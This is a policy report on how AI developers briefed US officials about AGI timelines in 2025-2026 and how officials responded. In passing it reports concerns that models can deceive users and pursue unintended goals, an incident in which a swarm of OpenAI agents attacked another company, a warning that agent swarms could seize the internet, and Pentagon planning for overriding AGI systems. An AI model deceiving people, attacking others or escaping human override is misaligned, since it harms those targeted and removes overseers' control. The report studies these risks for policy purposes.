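# How candidly AI developers should brief governments on when transformative AI may arrive

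## What does it mean to brief a government on AI timelines?

In a timeline briefing, a frontier AI developer tells public officials how soon it expects AI with a stated ability to exist. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable current models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A timeline briefing covers AI that may be coming, so it differs from an incident report or a notice that an existing model can already do something dangerous.

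Officials have a practical reason to want such briefings. Most policies have a lead time between the decision to adopt them and the day they work, so a government that waits for proof may start too late. Developers also see things that outsiders cannot, such as unreleased models and how much of their own research AI now does. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the amount of research done by AI the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in ability, and judge the companies best placed to track it.

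### Which AI the forecast is about

Companies and officials use four terms for advanced AI, often loosely.

Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term came into use through the funder Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser explains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who heard it took it to mean something much milder, like the "4th industrial revolution" of business talk. To show the size of the change, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The industrial revolution moved them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Some plans instead define the term by what the AI can do, because its abilities show up sooner than social change. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, described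 transformative AI as AI that could replace people in all remote work, including AI research.

Powerful AI is Anthropic's own term. Anthropic (2025) set it out in a submission of 6 March 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), with four properties:

1. It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, among them biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
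2. It can use every interface open to a person doing digital work, which takes in text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
3. It can reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a capable employee would.
4. It can act on the physical world through digital connections to laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools.

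This definition is more specific than most, but people could still disagree about whether a model meets it. Anyone can check whether a model can use a mouse, but whether it equals a Nobel laureate in "most disciplines" is a matter of judgement. A model might reach that level in mathematics long before it can run a laboratory.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs at human level across most intellectual tasks, but there is no agreed test for it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that AGI is "a weakly defined term" and offered a rough meaning, a system that handles increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields (*Testimony of Sam Altman*, 2025). In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make AGI measurable. They took a well-educated adult as the standard, divided intelligence into ten domains such as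 reasoning and memory, and scored models on adapted human psychological tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, now an old model, scored 57%.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. People often conflate it with AGI, so Bowman calls human-level systems "transformative AI" rather than "AGI" in *The Checklist*.

Whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived depends on the definition and test used, as events in September 2026 showed. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. The experts Musser interviewed that month for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* differed by years on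 its timing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI came with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks today's systems still need far too much data and computing power to qualify. Naming a test does not always settle the question, because scores can depend on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

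Under Microsoft and OpenAI's October 2025 contract, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts confirmed that AGI existed. In April 2026, the two companies replaced that condition with fixed dates, 2030 for the revenue share and 2032 for Microsoft's licence, according to *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) in the Chinese business publication Huxiu.

A forecast means little to an official until the forecaster has defined what is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The answers are 69 years apart, even though many readers would take the two questions to be the same. In war games held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time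 they thought they had.

A forecaster also has to say which stage of arrival a date refers to. A system may exist inside the company that built it, then spread into products and workplaces, and only later affect productivity or employment figures. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electric power into sector-wide productivity gains. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so past delays are a poor guide to future ones. Security officials need to know when a system will first exist, because a dangerous ability can matter before anyone sells it, while a labour ministry can work with a later date.

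### Forecasts as probabilities over dates

A timeline forecast is an estimate of how likely a defined level of AI is to arrive by a given date. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% or higher chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Open Philanthropy estimated in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

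Each of these is a single point. A full forecast gives the chance for a run of dates. Take an invented company that has settled on a definition of AGI and, at the start of year 1, believes the following:

| By the end of | Chance that AGI exists |
| --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 5% |
| Year 2 | 20% |
| Year 3 | 35% |
| Year 4 | 50% |
| Year 5 | 60% |
| Year 10 | 80% |

The remaining 20% covers later dates and the chance that AGI never comes. The company might present this to a minister in any of three ways.

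The statement "AGI could emerge as soon as year 1" gives the earliest date the speaker considers plausible. It is consistent with the table, but the chance of AGI by year 1 is one in twenty, and the speaker alone decides how small a chance still counts as plausible. So a more cautious colleague with the same beliefs would say year 2.

"We think it as likely as not by the end of year 4" gives the median date. It is the most informative of the three, though it leaves out the spread. A company with that median could put the chance of arrival by the end of year 2 at 2% or at 45%.

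"AGI will emerge in year 2" is a prediction with no stated uncertainty. In the table, the probability that AGI emerges that year is 15% (20% by the end of year 2 minus 5% by the end of year 1), so the company would be telling the minister something it thinks is 85% likely to be false.

A missed date also counts differently against each of the three statements. If year 1 ends without AGI, that is almost no evidence against the earliest-date statement, because the company gave that outcome a 95% chance. The statement is therefore safe to make, but its date passing tells a government little. A missed median is mild evidence against the forecaster, about as surprising as losing a coin toss, while a missed flat prediction is wrong.

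Suppose the minister is deciding whether to build a national AI testing laboratory, which would take three years to open. The minister needs to know that there is a 35% chance AGI arrives before then, but none of the three sentences includes that figure. The minister would think the laboratory would open a year before AGI if told only the median, and might decide it was already too late to build it if told only the earliest date.

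Companies sometimes slip from saying when powerful AI could arrive to saying when it will. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but on its website it summarised the same document with "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

### How a forecast reaches a government

Companies have six main channels, and the audience differs from one to the next.

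| Channel | Who receives it | Whether the public sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written comments | The agency that asked for them | Usually; agencies often publish comments, and a company can post its own |
| Testimony | Members of a legislative committee, who can ask questions | Yes, unless the committee closes the hearing |
| Closed meetings | The officials or lawmakers in the room | No, though a record that the meeting took place may come out |
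| Classified briefings | Officials with security clearance | No, and the law forbids those present to disclose the content |
| Published essays | Anyone, officials included | Yes |
| Securities filings | The financial regulator and investors | Yes, once the company files publicly |

Written comments usually answer a request for information (RFI), a US agency's public call for views before it makes policy. The Anthropic submission quoted above answered the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, which the National Science Foundation issued for OSTP on 6 February 2025. Altman gave his remarks on AGI as testimony to the Senate commerce committee in May 2025, and the committee put the text on its website.

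Outsiders know least about the closed channels, which leave little public record. In its submission, Anthropic asked the government to set up classified and unclassified channels between AI companies and the intelligence agencies, and to speed up security clearances for people in the industry. The stated purpose was to share threat intelligence, but companies could also use such channels to share forecasts.

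When a company or its head publishes an essay, they choose the subject and length and face no questions. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the risks of AI had become clear enough for binding regulation and compared the technology to cars, aeroplanes and drugs.

Unlike the other channels, securities filings are written mainly for investors rather than governments. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must tell investors what could go wrong, and they can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, but the company had confidentially submitted a draft to the regulator months earlier, so even this channel can begin in private. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. One risk,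 stated without a date or probability, is that the company's models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Amodei had been more definite in public in September, when he warned that in the next six to 12 months AI might gain the ability to lead a swarm of agents and seize the whole internet. Under the test used in the invented example, that is an earliest-date statement.

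### What candour requires

In a candid briefing, a company tells officials what it believes about AI timelines, how unsure it is, what evidence the belief is based on, and what the company stands to gain.

People within a company may disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. Bowman cautioned that most colleagues at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few major points in *The Checklist*, and Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A candid company therefore says whose forecast it is presenting and whether the staff who build the models share it.

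A briefing should express uncertainty as the table above does, with probabilities for several dates under one stated definition, because words like "soon" and "could" don't convey it. Officials also need to know whether a forecast rests on published test results, internal measurements that nobody outside the company has checked, or an experienced person's hunch. Each can be worth hearing. In his remark about Astra, Brockman candidly stated his belief and labeled it a personal view, but he gave officials no evidence to examine.

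Companies most easily leave out what they stand to gain from a forecast. When Huang announced in a post that AGI had arrived, he also told readers, by Huxiu's account, how much Nvidia hardware had gone into training Astra and that another 400,000 processors were on the way. Nvidia's interest was obvious there, but a developer's interest is harder to spot when it forecasts powerful AI and, in the same document, asks for cheaper energy or for limits on foreign rivals. Such an interest gives officials a reason to want a second opinion, though it does not make the forecast false, since people who expect a technology to matter tend to invest in it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

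Candour is also separate from accuracy: a company can report its beliefs and doubts faithfully and still be wrong about the date.

Some published plans for developers recommend warning officials early, but candour is disputed because it carries two risks. A government that believes powerful AI is close may race to get it before its rivals and take less care over safety. And if the AI does not arrive when a company led officials to expect it, they may ignore that company's next warning, even if it is right.

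## What did AI developers tell the US government in 2025?

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that they expected AI at or above human level before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Neither gave a probability. Google mentioned progress towards AGI in one sentence of its submission and gave no date. The three companies wrote to the White House mostly about other things, such as electricity, export rules and state laws.

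### The White House request

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed an order calling for an AI Action Plan. Two weeks later the National Science Foundation, acting for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), issued a request for information. The agency asked the public for the "highest priority policy actions" and suggested about twenty topics, including chips, energy and export controls. It did not ask when advanced AI might arrive, so any company that gave a date did so unprompted.

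The rules also limited each response to 15 pages and required the respondent to declare that it contained no confidential or business-proprietary information, because the government might publish it. A company that wanted to show officials test results from an unreleased model therefore also had to use a private channel.

NITRD, which coordinates federal research on computing, holds 10,068 comments in the official archive, *Comments Received in Response to*, after staff removed duplicates and off-topic submissions. In a White House statement, OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, took the number as a sign of deep public interest in AI. Just Security, a website on law and national security, compared submissions from companies, think tanks and trade groups. Their shared themes were energy, state laws, export controls, government use of AI, national security and copyright, but not timelines.

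The companies knew the administration's attitude to AI safety when they wrote. A month earlier, Vice President Vance had told the AI Action Summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* found the word "safety" once in Google's submission and nowhere in Meta's. Anthropic used it only in the names of institutes and of a report.

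### Anthropic's four wordings

Between October 2024 and March 2025, Anthropic and its chief executive described the timing of powerful AI in four texts:

- In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer.
- In a statement on the Paris summit (February 2025), Anthropic wrote "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".
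- In the submission to OSTP (6 March 2025), Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and also that it "will be built during this Administration".
- In a summary of the submission on its website, Anthropic wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

The earliest date for transformative AI hardly changes across the four statements, but the latest date changes a great deal. Amodei's essay gave no latest date. Four months later, Anthropic set it at 2030, with the words "almost certainly", and did not explain what had changed its mind. In March, Anthropic moved it to January 2029, when the administration leaves office, and dropped the word "almost". On its website, Anthropic moved it to early 2027 and attributed the sentence to Amodei's essay, which had warned that its early date might be far too early.

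The Paris statement would help an official most of the four. It gives an early date and a nearly certain latest date, so a reader can tell that Anthropic placed most of the probability between 2026 and 2030. But it doesn't specify how likely Anthropic thought the early date was, since "possibly" might mean 10% or 40%.

The three texts from 2025 could all reflect the same beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic thought powerful AI had a 50% chance of arriving by the middle of 2027, 85% by January 2029 and 97% by the end of 2030. The Paris statement and "could emerge as soon as late 2026" would then both describe its view fairly. "Will be built during this Administration" would omit the 15% chance that it would take longer. The website's statement would be worse, because the company would be saying it expected something it thought less likely than not.

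An official's impression therefore depended on which text, and even which page, they read. Anthropic's submission opened with the unhedged prediction, gave the hedged date on page 2, and repeated the unhedged prediction in its conclusion on page 10. On page 3, it also anticipated "dramatic capability advancements" over the next two to four years, especially in biological weapons and cybersecurity. In the trade press, PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reported the hedged version, a projection that AI "may rival Nobel laureates in reasoning ability" as early as late 2026, but omitted three of the four properties by which Anthropic defines powerful AI.

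Anthropic's account of the risks changed too. In Paris, it had warned that AI models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals, and had cited expert concern about "loss of control". Its March submission discussed biological weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of models at length, but did not mention deception. It raised control only when proposing a study of security for "highly agentic models". In Paris, Anthropic had also wanted governments to "enforce the transparency" of companies' safety plans, but in March it asked the administration to find ways to "encourage" companies to share more. Anthropic may simply have been choosing arguments that this administration would listen to. Still, the White House got a firmer date than the Paris audience and a less complete account of the risks.

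### OpenAI

In OpenAI's submission of 13 March, Lehane (2025), the company's vice-president of global affairs, wrote that America's AI sector "approaches" AGI, but gave no date for its arrival. He also described China's ruling party as determined to overtake the United States by 2030. A hurried reader could easily mistake 2030 for OpenAI's forecast of when AGI will arrive.

Eight weeks later, in written testimony for the Senate commerce committee's hearing of 8 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident" of reaching AGI "during President Trump's time in office". He recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told senators in 2016 that AGI was probably between 10 and 100 years away.

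The two forecasts are closer together than Altman made them sound. Brockman's range ran from 2026 to 2116, and January 2029 falls near its early end. But OpenAI had gone from a ninety-year range to a single deadline less than four years away, for a milestone that Altman called "weakly defined" in the same testimony. His rough definition sets no threshold for how complex the problems must be or how many fields count, so OpenAI could declare the forecast met under a wide range of outcomes.

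Altman was more careful about the years in between. He wrote that in 2025 OpenAI "will release" tools for sophisticated software engineering and agents that can run errands such as booking a doctor's appointment. In 2026 AI "may unlock" a wave of scientific breakthroughs by designing experiments, and in 2027 robots "could" bring productivity gains to physical work. His verbs weaken as the dates get further away, as one would expect if he were less sure about later years, but he used the word "confident" about AGI, the largest claim and possibly the most distant.

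Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), gave senators a rather different account that day in *Winning the AI Race*. Smith compared AI to electricity, as a general purpose technology that would shape how Americans live and work "between now and the middle of this century", and stressed how long such technologies take to spread. Edison lit a bulb in 1878, and more than 700 million people still have no electricity at home. The two accounts are compatible because Smith was writing about widespread use and Altman about the first system.

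OpenAI neither repeated nor withdrew Altman's forecast in its next long policy letter to the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). In September, OSTP (2025) had asked the public which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI. Lehane (2025) responded for OpenAI on 27 October with 11 pages of proposals, which mention AGI only in describing the company's mission.

The October letter contains numerical forecasts. OpenAI estimated that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to US economic growth over three years. The company's building plans for the next five years would need about a fifth of the existing US workforce in trades such as specialised electricians and mechanics. Lehane also promised that OpenAI would help 10 million Americans improve their AI skills by 2030, about a year after the date by which Altman was confident AGI would arrive. Lehane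 did not discuss how AGI might affect the jobs those people were training for.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions AGI once, on page 10 of 12. Google wrote there that rapid advances in frontier AI, "including progress toward Artificial General Intelligence", showed the need for new federal efforts on leadership and national security. It did not define the term or estimate how far off AGI was, and it left AGI out of the summary on its blog. Anthropic, by contrast, had made its forecast firmer when it summarised its submission for the public.

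Google also complained that policymakers had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. It did not warn that something unprecedented was close, and such a warning would have fit poorly with that complaint.

Microsoft and Meta mostly made policy requests in the consultation. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft wanted a modern electricity grid, access to publicly funded data, training for workers and laws against deepfake fraud. Meta devoted most of its submission to defending open models, which anyone can download and run. Platformer reported that Meta told the administration such models were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". PYMNTS opened its entry on Anthropic with the forecast but reported none from Microsoft, Meta or Amazon.

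Later in the spring, Google, Anthropic, Amazon and IBM commented on a separate federal plan for AI research. According to Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* (2025), they asked for more research funding, a role in setting standards and more partnerships with government.

### A forecast from outside the industry

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that does not build AI models, sent OSTP a more precise forecast than any of the developers did. Its *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025) reported forecasts that "weaker" AGI would emerge as early as 2026 and "strong" AGI in 2030. Weaker AGI meant systems that could take over much of the thinking work people do at a computer, which is close to what some plans call transformative AI. Strong AGI meant robotic systems well beyond human ability, able for instance to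 assemble a car from written instructions.

The two definitions and two dates let an official see that software might replace office work years before robots replace factory work. But FAI was passing on other people's forecasts and, like the companies, gave no probabilities. Further down, it gave its own view that AI seemed likely to surpass people in most cognitive domains "within the next year or two", which is bolder than "as early as 2026". It also acknowledged that experts disagree widely about how near and how severe the risks are, and recommended "a large dose of humility".

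FAI's comment shows that short timelines were already circulating in Washington among people who weren't selling AI models. It is weak evidence that the timelines were right, since FAI may have relied on the same public forecasts and company statements as everyone else.

### What evidence they offered

Anthropic based its date on "current research trajectories" and referred readers to Amodei's essay. On its website it added that its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its programming tool, Claude Code, were more capable and more independent than their predecessors, and that other companies' systems had improved too. These improvements make it plausible that progress was fast, but they aren't enough to tell whether the date should be 2027 or 2032.

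Anthropic had firmer evidence about existing models. Its internal tests showed "concerning improvements" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to support parts of biological weapons development, and it had checked this in exercises with the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes. It had also tested R1, a free model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. These findings support Anthropic's request for government testing even if powerful AI does not arrive when the company expects.

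OpenAI's case rested on three "scaling principles", which Lehane set out in March and Altman repeated almost word for word in May:

1. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each tenfold increase in resources therefore adds the same amount of intelligence.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.
3. AI takes less and less time to beat humans on a new benchmark. The typical time had fallen from 20 years to five, and then to one or two.

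Together, the first two principles give a rate of progress. If training costs fall as fast as the costs of use (OpenAI's principle covers only use), a developer with a fixed budget can afford ten times the effective resources each year, and so gains one equal step of intelligence a year. A developer that also multiplies its budget by ten each year gains two. Predicting when AGI will arrive also requires knowing how many steps remain. On a fixed budget, three steps would take three years and ten would take ten. OpenAI did not say how many it thought remained.

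Its example for the second principle doesn't quite fit either. OpenAI wrote that the price per token, the small unit of text that models process, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. If prices fell tenfold a year, as the principle says, the drop over that period would have been about 30-fold at most. The example does show prices falling fast, but the principle underestimates the drop by a factor of five, so it is only a rough guide to future prices.

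The third principle comes closest to evidence about AGI because it compares AI with people. But a benchmark covers only what its designers could put into a test, and AI can pass many such tests without being able to do a whole job.

In May, OpenAI supported the word "confident" with the same three principles it had given for "approaches" in March. It did not explain to the Senate in writing why it had become willing to name a deadline in those eight weeks.

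Google wrote that the computing power used in training had historically doubled every six months. It also cited projections that the power demand of AI data centres would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. A reader could infer that the industry expected to build much larger models, but Google did not estimate how capable those models would be.

### What they asked for

| Who | Date in 2025 | Forecast | Stated uncertainty | Main requests |
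| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 6 March | Powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and built before January 2029 | "Could" for the first date, none for the second | Government testing of models, tighter chip controls, better security at AI companies, 50 gigawatts of power by 2027, more AI in federal agencies, economic monitoring |
| Lehane, for OpenAI | 13 March | The sector "approaches" AGI, no date | None | Relief from state laws, easier exports to friendly countries, the right to train on copyrighted work, infrastructure finance, faster federal purchasing |
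| Google | 13 March | "Progress toward" AGI, no date | None | Energy permits, lighter export rules, federal law in place of state laws, the right to train on copyrighted work, easier federal purchasing |
| FAI | 14 March | Weaker AGI as early as 2026, strong AGI in 2030 | Experts differ widely on the risks | Live monitoring of frontier AI, compulsory disclosure, tighter chip controls, faster energy construction, help for displaced workers |
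| Altman, for OpenAI | 8 May | AGI before January 2029 | "Confident", but AGI is "weakly defined" | More chips, training data, energy and supercomputers |
| Lehane, for OpenAI | 27 October | None for AGI | None | 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, manufacturing tax credits, relief from state laws, a stronger federal testing centre |

Many of these requests would make sense for the companies whether AGI was two years away or twenty. A developer saves money if it can train on copyrighted books without paying and follow one federal law instead of fifty state ones. Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek's success to argue for policies they already wanted. An official could not learn much about OpenAI's timeline from its desire for cheaper electricity.

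Anthropic tied its requests more closely to its forecast. It expected training a single frontier model to take about five gigawatts by 2027, and it proposed 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by that year. The United States added 51 gigawatts of capacity in total in 2024, according to OpenAI. Anthropic also wanted tighter controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale to China, and more money for the officials who enforce export rules.

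Anthropic asked for little on jobs, given that it expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within about two years. It proposed that the Census Bureau add questions about AI to its surveys, that the White House track investment in computing, and that agencies study how AI might change the tax base. Better statistics would be useful, but they would show job losses only after they had begun. FAI went further and proposed that the Labor Department open its services for dislocated workers to people whose occupations were at high risk of automation.

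OpenAI gave the government useful figures on lead times but did not compare them with a date for AGI. In March, it wrote that approval for a cloud service to handle federal data took 12 to 18 months, that the clearance a company needs for secret work could take a year or longer, and that a transmission line could take 10 years or more. An approval process that began that month would have finished between March and September 2026, just before Anthropic's earliest date for powerful AI. A transmission line started then would have been ready around 2035, long after the deadline Altman gave the Senate. If OpenAI had compared its lead times with AGI dates, officials could have seen which projects to start immediately and which would finish too late to matter.

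The developers also differed on how much the government should be able to find out for itself. FAI, which wanted the most, proposed a round-the-clock centre to monitor frontier AI. The centre would obtain current information from the companies by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. Anthropic wanted the government to build up its own testing, and thought developers should have to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security. OpenAI preferred a "purely voluntary" arrangement in which companies would share information in return for protection from state laws. In October it added that sensitive technical data that companies shared should be exempt from public-records law. Google supported voluntary evaluations and urged the government to oppose any disclosure rule that would expose trade secrets.

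None of the three developers asked the government to collect companies' timeline forecasts or to check them.

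## How have officials responded to the forecasts?

US officials did little in 2025 in response to the developers' forecasts. The White House left AGI out of the policy chapters of its AI Action Plan, though Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to prepare for AGI. Officials did far more in 2026, after Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking skills and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company. They cited events like these more often than predictions when explaining their actions.

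Officials who act after a forecast may have done so for other reasons. The clearest sign of influence is an official citing the forecast when explaining a decision, but officials may cite a warning to support something they already wanted. They may also act on a private briefing and never mention it.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025, about four months after the developers submitted their comments. The plan's three policy chapters, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), do not mention AGI or superintelligence and give no date for AI reaching any level of ability. Their closest statement to a forecast is a warning that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", for example from cyberattacks and biological weapons.

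The White House also wrote that AI was at an "early stage" and that slow adoption was holding it back more than a shortage of models. This view is closer to what Microsoft's president told the Senate in May, when he compared AI to electricity, than to Altman's confidence in AGI before January 2029. One proposal was for a new research hub at the Labor Department that would plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels", but the White House did not describe the levels or estimate how likely each was.

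The developers and the think tank FAI nevertheless got much of what they had asked for:

| Request | Who asked | What the plan contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government testing of frontier models | Anthropic | Tests for national security risks, in partnership with developers |
| More power for data centres | Anthropic, Google | Exemptions from environmental review and use of federal land, but no target in gigawatts |
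| Easier federal purchasing | OpenAI, Google | A shared purchasing system that lets agencies choose among several models |
| Easier exports to friendly countries | OpenAI | Export packages of chips, models and software for allies |
| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | No federal AI funding for states with "burdensome" rules, though the rules would stay in force |
| Tighter chip controls | Anthropic, FAI | Work on checking where exported chips are, and new controls on parts for chip-making machines |
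| Economic monitoring | Anthropic | Studies of AI's effect on jobs, from data that agencies "already collect" |
| Help for displaced workers | FAI | Money for retraining, and guidance to states on who qualifies |
| Compulsory disclosure by developers | FAI | Nothing |
| The right to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Nothing |

This overlap is weak evidence that the forecasts persuaded officials. Most of the adopted requests would help the companies whether AGI was near or far, and the administration had started cutting environmental rules before the plan came out. The requests that depended most on a short timeline were less successful. The White House set no target comparable to the 50 gigawatts Anthropic had wanted by 2027. Anthropic had also asked for tighter controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, but shortly before releasing the plan, the administration reversed its position and moved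 to allow exports to China.

Anthropic objected to that reversal in a statement on the day of the release, and wished the White House had done more to make developers report on their safety testing. It did not complain about the missing date. Its own wording on timing had also become less specific. It now said powerful AI would come "in the coming years", whereas in March it had told the White House to expect it before January 2029.

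### The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI

Congress went further in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets defence policy, which passed into law on 18 December 2025. Section 1535 requires the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its duties, as they stand in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), include:

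- writing a policy on how the Pentagon will evaluate, adopt and govern AI more advanced than anything that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence"
- analysing the forecast path of technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons
- assessing whether US adversaries are pursuing AGI, and how to defend against their use of it
- working out how commanders can override such systems

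The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee, and most of the other members are senior officers and under secretaries. The committee had to start by 1 April 2026, must meet at least every three months, and must send Congress a report, with a public version, by 31 January 2027. It closes at the end of 2027, about a year before the date by which Altman had told the Senate to expect AGI.

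The drafters clearly had AGI in mind, since an earlier bill in the U.S. Congress, S.2604, would have named the body the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". But section 1535 does not name any company or date, or require the committee to ask developers for their forecasts. It defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so the members will have to decide for themselves what AGI means.

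It is unclear how much the committee has done. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that it existed, although the Pentagon was not required to announce it. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and they estimate that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They also quote a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well an AI system's aims match the aims of the people in charge of it). A department that holds that view could take AGI very seriously and still spend little time on the dangers.

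At least one senator treated an uncertain forecast as a reason to plan. In a letter of 3 March 2026, included in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Banks wrote that "many experts predict" AI may soon match or surpass people at various tasks, including AI research. He wrote that since nobody knew whether this would happen quickly or slowly, the Pentagon should prepare for a variety of possibilities, and he asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. However, he did not attribute the prediction to any developer, and most of the letter was about China, whose company DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community in 2025.

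House interest in AGI continued in June 2026, when Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon.

### Doubt in Congress

The defence act is weak evidence of what most members of Congress believed. It is one of the few bills that Congress has to pass every year, and this one had nearly two dozen provisions on AI alone, so a member could easily vote for it without having a view on section 1535.

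People who followed Congress in 2025 reported widespread disbelief. Marsh, a visiting fellow at the AI safety centre Constellation, wrote in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that only "a handful of individuals" across the three branches of government understood what was going on, and that almost nobody took the companies seriously when they said they meant to build superintelligence. Marsh attributed the lack of political will mostly to policymakers not grasping that AGI might be only a few years away, and proposed a joint committee of both houses that could compel the heads of AI companies to hand over information, including confidential material. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a similar account from an AI policy adviser, who said in June 2025 that Congress generally did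 not believe the companies' statements about superintelligence, with some important exceptions.

These are impressions, one of them from a single unnamed person, and the writers who report them fear an AI catastrophe and want governments to act. But a senator and a developer have since given similar accounts. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) recalled hearing about AI's threat to humankind "for years" and doubted that everyone in Congress had been listening to the experts. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it had been hard to convince most policymakers that AI needed anything other than a hands-off approach.

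### Amodei's June essay

Amodei explained that the warnings had been about something nobody could yet see. People who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw a product like the latest app or cryptocurrency. Even willing lawmakers would have struggled to write good rules, because developers did not know exactly what form the dangers would take. Anthropic had therefore limited itself to modest requests, such as transparency laws, export controls and better data on jobs.

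Amodei believed officials could now see the evidence for themselves. The main example was Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills Anthropic had announced in April 2026. Models like it could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. Amodei wrote that many policymakers had become more open to acting.

Amodei also made a new forecast in the essay. Scaling laws describe how AI's abilities grow with computing power, and he thought powerful AI likely if they held for "only a year or two longer", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. An official using this forecast needs one probability for the laws holding and another for powerful AI following if they do. If these were 70% and 80%, for example, the chance of powerful AI arriving this way would be 56%. Amodei cited more than a decade of evidence for the laws but gave neither probability.

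Amodei asked Congress to require independent testing of the largest models for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and to let the government block models when those risks were unacceptable. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that the proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Trump had just issued an executive order on AI, and Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step.

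### The September essay and the replies

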